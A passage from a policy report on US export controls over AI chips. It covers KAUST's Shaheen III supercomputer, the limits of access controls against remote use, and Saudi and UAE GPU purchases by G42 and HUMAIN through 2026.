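KAUST's March 2024 terms limited both Shaheen III and Ibex to fields such as solar energy, crops and Red Sea ecology, and did not list general work on language models. In October 2024 KAUST opened Ibex to any lawful research and added data science to the permitted subjects for Shaheen III's CPU partition. The rules for the GPU partition are unpublished, but they must allow work on language models, since KAUST has advertised the partition for that purpose.

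To reach the GPUs, a user connects to KAUST's network, through a VPN if off campus, and opens a virtual desktop in a web browser with a password and a Duo check. The desktop runs on KAUST's computers and sends only an image to the user's screen. From the desktop, the user connects to an intermediate machine and then to the GPU partition, whose working storage is encrypted. All traffic therefore passes through one entrance that KAUST can monitor. If KAUST has disabled file transfers from the desktop, copying out large amounts of data is also difficult. The 64-GPU limit probably has little to do with export control. KAUST asks users who want more to show that their programs run well on more GPUs, which is a normal way to share a busy machine.

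Two other sets of rules cover GPUs outside Shaheen III. KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure* requires export compliance and procurement staff to review every request to buy a high-performance GPU, even for a single workstation. In June 2026 KAUST offered its researchers temporary use of 64 H100s and 64 H200s, a later Hopper chip, in a cloud cluster called Orix. The application form, KAUST's *Cloud Request on Orix* (2026), says that KAUST will log and monitor all use. It also bars all projects with outside collaborators, "whether formal or informal", which rules out a project like AceGPT.

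### What the controls can prevent

Smuggling is probably the smaller risk. Shaheen III's superchips sit on liquid-cooled blades made for HPE's cabinets, which makes them harder to resell than ordinary H100 servers. HPE's engineers would also probably notice if cabinets went missing.

Remote use is much harder to stop. KAUST forbids users to share accounts, and its login system should keep out most strangers. But an approved researcher in Thuwal can run a job for a colleague in Shenzhen, and it will look like any other job on the system. The 64-GPU limit would not prevent this. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 64 of the GPUs could repeat the training of AceGPT-7B in about 14 hours.

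The November 2026 rule is BIS's first attempt to control remote use of this kind directly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that it requires data centres to investigate who owns or controls their customers. An exporter needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau. The rule can also apply to chips already delivered if their use changes.

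Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100-type GPU manages about 1,000 trillion operations at 16 bits, so the threshold in GPUs is

12,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 16) = 750

KAUST could therefore let Chinese companies use about a quarter of its GPU partition before this control applied, although its licence may well forbid that. The control might not cover collaboration between universities at all, since Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to companies.

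Controls on access also do little to restrict the use of what the machine produces. The January 2025 rule would have restricted exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of some advanced closed models, but BIS removed that provision in November 2026. If KAUST publishes a model openly, developers in China can download it. The ban on national security and intelligence work, if KAUST enforces it on the GPUs too, should keep the Saudi security services from running their own programs there, but it would not stop them from using published research on recognising faces or sorting Arabic social media posts.

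## Chip purchases by the UAE and Saudi Arabia since 2023

KAUST's 2023 order was an early Gulf purchase of AI chips. By the time the university took over its 2,800 Grace Hoppers in October 2025, state-backed companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE were planning for hundreds of thousands of chips. Far fewer seem to have arrived, and neither country has published a full count.

### The UAE from Falcon to G42

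In August 2023 the UAE was further along than Saudi Arabia. The state-owned Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had already trained a language model, Falcon, on 384 A100s over two months and released it, according to the *Financial Times* article that Today in the Markets reposted. The newspaper also reported that the UAE had secured access to thousands of Nvidia chips, and that its government had bought a new batch for language models and cloud services. It did not give an exact number or name the type of chip, so these purchases cannot be matched to a particular machine, as one can try to do for KAUST.

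The Falcon figures are plausible. The main version at the time had 40 billion parameters, and the institute trained it on about a trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that takes about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. To finish in 60 days, each A100 would have to perform about 120 trillion operations a second, slightly more than the Noor team reported. Shaheen III's GPU partition could repeat the run in two and a half days.

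A person familiar with Abu Dhabi's thinking told the newspaper that the UAE wanted its own computing power and talent so it would "not be dependent on the Chinese or the Americans". The institute had trained Falcon on Amazon's cloud, which made the model an odd start. Talent was also a problem. The heads of two European AI companies said they had refused offers from Gulf state funds of computing resources in exchange for code and expertise.

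The UAE soon sided with the United States. Its main AI company, G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Varma notes in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* that Microsoft said in 2024 it would invest $1.5 billion in the company.

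In May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the US unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would lead the first gigawatt, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 (2025) is building for OpenAI. As of 26 October 2026, the cluster's first 200 megawatts were still "expected" to start that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), and G42 does not seem to have announced since then that they are running.

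### Saudi purchases after KAUST

The next big Saudi plan came in September 2024, when the government's data and AI authority, which developed ALLaM, announced a data centre with Nvidia that would have more than 5,000 GPUs. In May 2025 Nvidia still described the authority's 5,000 GPUs as a future deployment, now planned with the newer Blackwell generation. Neither side seems to have reported a delivery. HUMAIN has since taken over ALLaM and may also have taken over the hardware plan, but that is a guess.

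HUMAIN began in May 2025 with a plan for up to 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. A GB300 system combines Grace CPUs with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, an improved version of Blackwell. In November 2025, HUMAIN announced a much larger plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the United States over three years. Fortune (2025) reported that HUMAIN also had a $10 billion deal with AMD for 500 megawatts and an agreement with Qualcomm for another 200 megawatts.

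On 19 November 2025 the US government approved a small part of this. According to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, HUMAIN and G42 could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if they met security and reporting requirements. The department did not publish these requirements, and Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not describe them either.

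In August 2025 HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, promised to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in the first quarter of 2026, each with up to 100 megawatts of capacity (Gad, *HUMAIN to open data centers in Riyadh, Dammam in early 2026*, 2025). By March 2026 both were still under construction and the opening had slipped to the second quarter (MEA Tech Watch, *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion*, 2026).

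Some of HUMAIN's chips are now in use. On 31 August 2026, Cisco (2026) announced that systems with AMD's MI355X GPUs were live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers. The partners plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027, and Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports a target of up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. In September, HUMAIN launched a cloud service on Nvidia B300s, which are Blackwell Ultra GPUs in more conventional servers. Middle East AI News reports that customers, including the Saudi Ministry of Commerce, were already using more than 90 percent of the cluster. HUMAIN does not seem to have published the cluster's size, so this percentage does not show how much computing capacity is in use.

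In October came The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the details:

- 14 megawatts of B300s, or about 6,000 GPUs, with deployment starting in late 2026
- 50 megawatts of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, for an unnamed US customer by June 2027
- 20 megawatts of Vera Rubin for HUMAIN's own cloud by July or August 2027

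The two Vera Rubin projects would together have about 21,000 GPUs, and both still depended on final agreements. HUMAIN did not say whether the 84 megawatts were part of its earlier targets. But its own share is 34 megawatts, and in September it had planned to expand its Nvidia cloud to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027. The only new part of the October plan may therefore be the 50 megawatts for the American customer.

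HUMAIN's funding is partly in place. Aramco bought 49 percent of the company on 1 November 2026, and a week later the state infrastructure fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The smaller of two loans is for GPUs using about 25 megawatts, and the larger is for grid connections that could serve a gigawatt.

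Here is how the purchases stood in early December 2026:

| Buyer | Chips | Announced | US licence | Conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAUST | About 2,800 GH200s | September 2022 | Granted, date unknown | Unpublished | Delivered and in use |
| UAE government | "Thousands" of Nvidia chips | Reported August 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Saudi Data and AI Authority | 5,000 Nvidia GPUs | September 2024 | None known | None known | No known delivery |
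| HUMAIN | 18,000 GB300s | May 2025 | Probably within the November 2025 approval | As for that approval | No known delivery |
| HUMAIN | AMD MI355Xs, number unknown | May 2025 | Required, details unpublished | Unpublished | Running by August 2026 |
| HUMAIN | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | November 2025 | Approved | Security and reporting, details unpublished | Some B300s running, total unknown |
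| G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | November 2025 | Approved, and not needed since July 2026 | Security and reporting, details unpublished | Deliveries unknown |
| HUMAIN | About 27,000 B300s and Vera Rubin GPUs | October 2026 | Unclear for Vera Rubin | Unknown | B300s due from late 2026, the rest in 2027 |

The rows overlap, so their numbers can't simply be added up. HUMAIN's 18,000 GB300s, for example, would probably count toward its 35,000.

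### How 35,000 GB300s compare with Shaheen III

In number of chips, each approval is 12.5 times the size of Shaheen III's GPU partition. The newer chips are also faster. Nvidia gives a GB300 rack of 72 GPUs a peak of 180 petaflop/s at 16 bits, or 2.5 petaflop/s per GPU, and a GH200 a peak of 0.99. Both figures leave out sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the advertised speed by skipping some of the zeros in a model. The totals are:

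35,000 × 2.5 = 87,500 petaflop/s

2,800 × 0.99 = 2,772 petaflop/s

Each approval therefore allows about 32 times the computing power of KAUST's machine, and the ratio is the same at 8-bit precision. Comparing the GB300's 4-bit speed with the GH200's 8-bit speed would give a ratio of about 95, but the comparison would not be like for like.

Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with one Grace CPU and two GPUs. If the Commerce Department was counting modules, each approval covers 70,000 GPUs and the ratio is about 63. The lower count is more likely, because the Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt can power about 500,000 of the approved chips, or 2 kilowatts each, close to the 2.3 kilowatts per GPU in HUMAIN's plan for its B300s.

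At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, 35,000 of these GPUs could do the computation used to train GPT-4 in a week, while Shaheen III would need seven months. Training Grok 4 would take them five and a half months, compared with 14 years on Shaheen III. A company that put its whole allowance into one cluster could have trained a leading model of mid-2025, but KAUST could not.

HUMAIN will probably need more than its allowance. The 6,000 B300s in the October plan would leave room for the equivalent of 29,000 GB300s. The 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs will exceed that if each is more than about 1.4 times as fast as a GB300, and Nvidia advertises a much bigger improvement. HUMAIN or its American customer would then need another licence.

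Since 10 July 2026, the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and several American companies have been able to receive AI chips in the UAE without a licence, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Under the rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define "become U.S. companies".

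### The dispute over the sales

Supporters argue that a country which builds its AI industry on American chips will stay with American suppliers and accept American security rules. Mohammed Soliman makes this case for the Middle East Institute, adding that clear rules would encourage other countries to choose US technology over Chinese technology. The best evidence for this argument is that G42 dropped Chinese hardware and KAUST's new president was ready to drop Chinese partners. The UAE has also promised to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

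But Saudi Arabia's tie to the US is much looser in software. HUMAIN bought American chips and then had the Chinese company MiniMax build its Arabic model, and Fortune reported that Aramco, now HUMAIN's second-largest owner, has been open about using models from China's DeepSeek. Supporters of the chip sales could reply that Huawei would sell the Gulf chips if the US refused to. AraLLaMA was trained on Huawei processors, which shows that using them was technically possible by 2024. But this is weak evidence about what the Gulf would buy, because KAUST's partners in that project were in Shenzhen.

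Critics worry most that the chips could be diverted. According to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026), in November 2026 Bloomberg traced a GB300 rack at a Shanghai data centre to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which said it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer under a US licence. Nobody has explained how it got to China. The rack weighs more than 1.5 tonnes, so bulk alone does not stop smuggling, which somewhat weakens the case that KAUST's Shaheen III supercomputer is safe from diversion.

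The case involved a single rack of 72 GPUs, which did not come from the Gulf. Supporters can also point out that a serial number in a Chinese loan filing exposed it, and that the US government keeps an export control officer in the UAE. A state company that depends on future American shipments has a lot to lose by reselling chips. Still, the case shows that a licence is not enough if nobody checks where the hardware is a year later.

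Remote access is the more serious objection, because a cloud company's business is to let other people use its chips. Freifeld reports that G42's earlier licences were contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told her the July rule left no room for further debate in the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the rule on the same day, citing reported concerns about diversion to China. She also said the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. This is a reason to doubt that Washington judged the exemption on security alone, though it does not show that any chips have been diverted.

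The government says G42's exemption does not override its rules on end uses and end users. The remote-access rule of November 2026 should also affect G42 and HUMAIN more than KAUST. A GB300 GPU counts for at least 40,000 units of processing performance, so the rule's threshold of 12 million units equals at most 300 GPUs, less than one percent of either company's allowance. The rule's effect will depend on whether cloud companies can tell who really owns their customers, and on whether BIS checks.

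The last objection is that the US is letting computing power move abroad. Soliman replies that America needs more capacity than it can build alone, and that Gulf data centres can serve American companies. The plans partly support his reply. Stargate UAE is for OpenAI, and the unnamed US customer would get 60 percent of the power in HUMAIN's October plan. Supporters can count that customer's share as American capacity, but it would be in Saudi Arabia and depend on Saudi electricity.

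Stargate UAE would also be within range of Iranian missiles. In March 2026, after the US and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and their services were still disrupted in September. Iran's armed forces later named Stargate UAE as a target. Reuters reported that the UAE is now replacing the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some possibly underground (cited in Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the new plan, what it would cost or how long it would delay the project.
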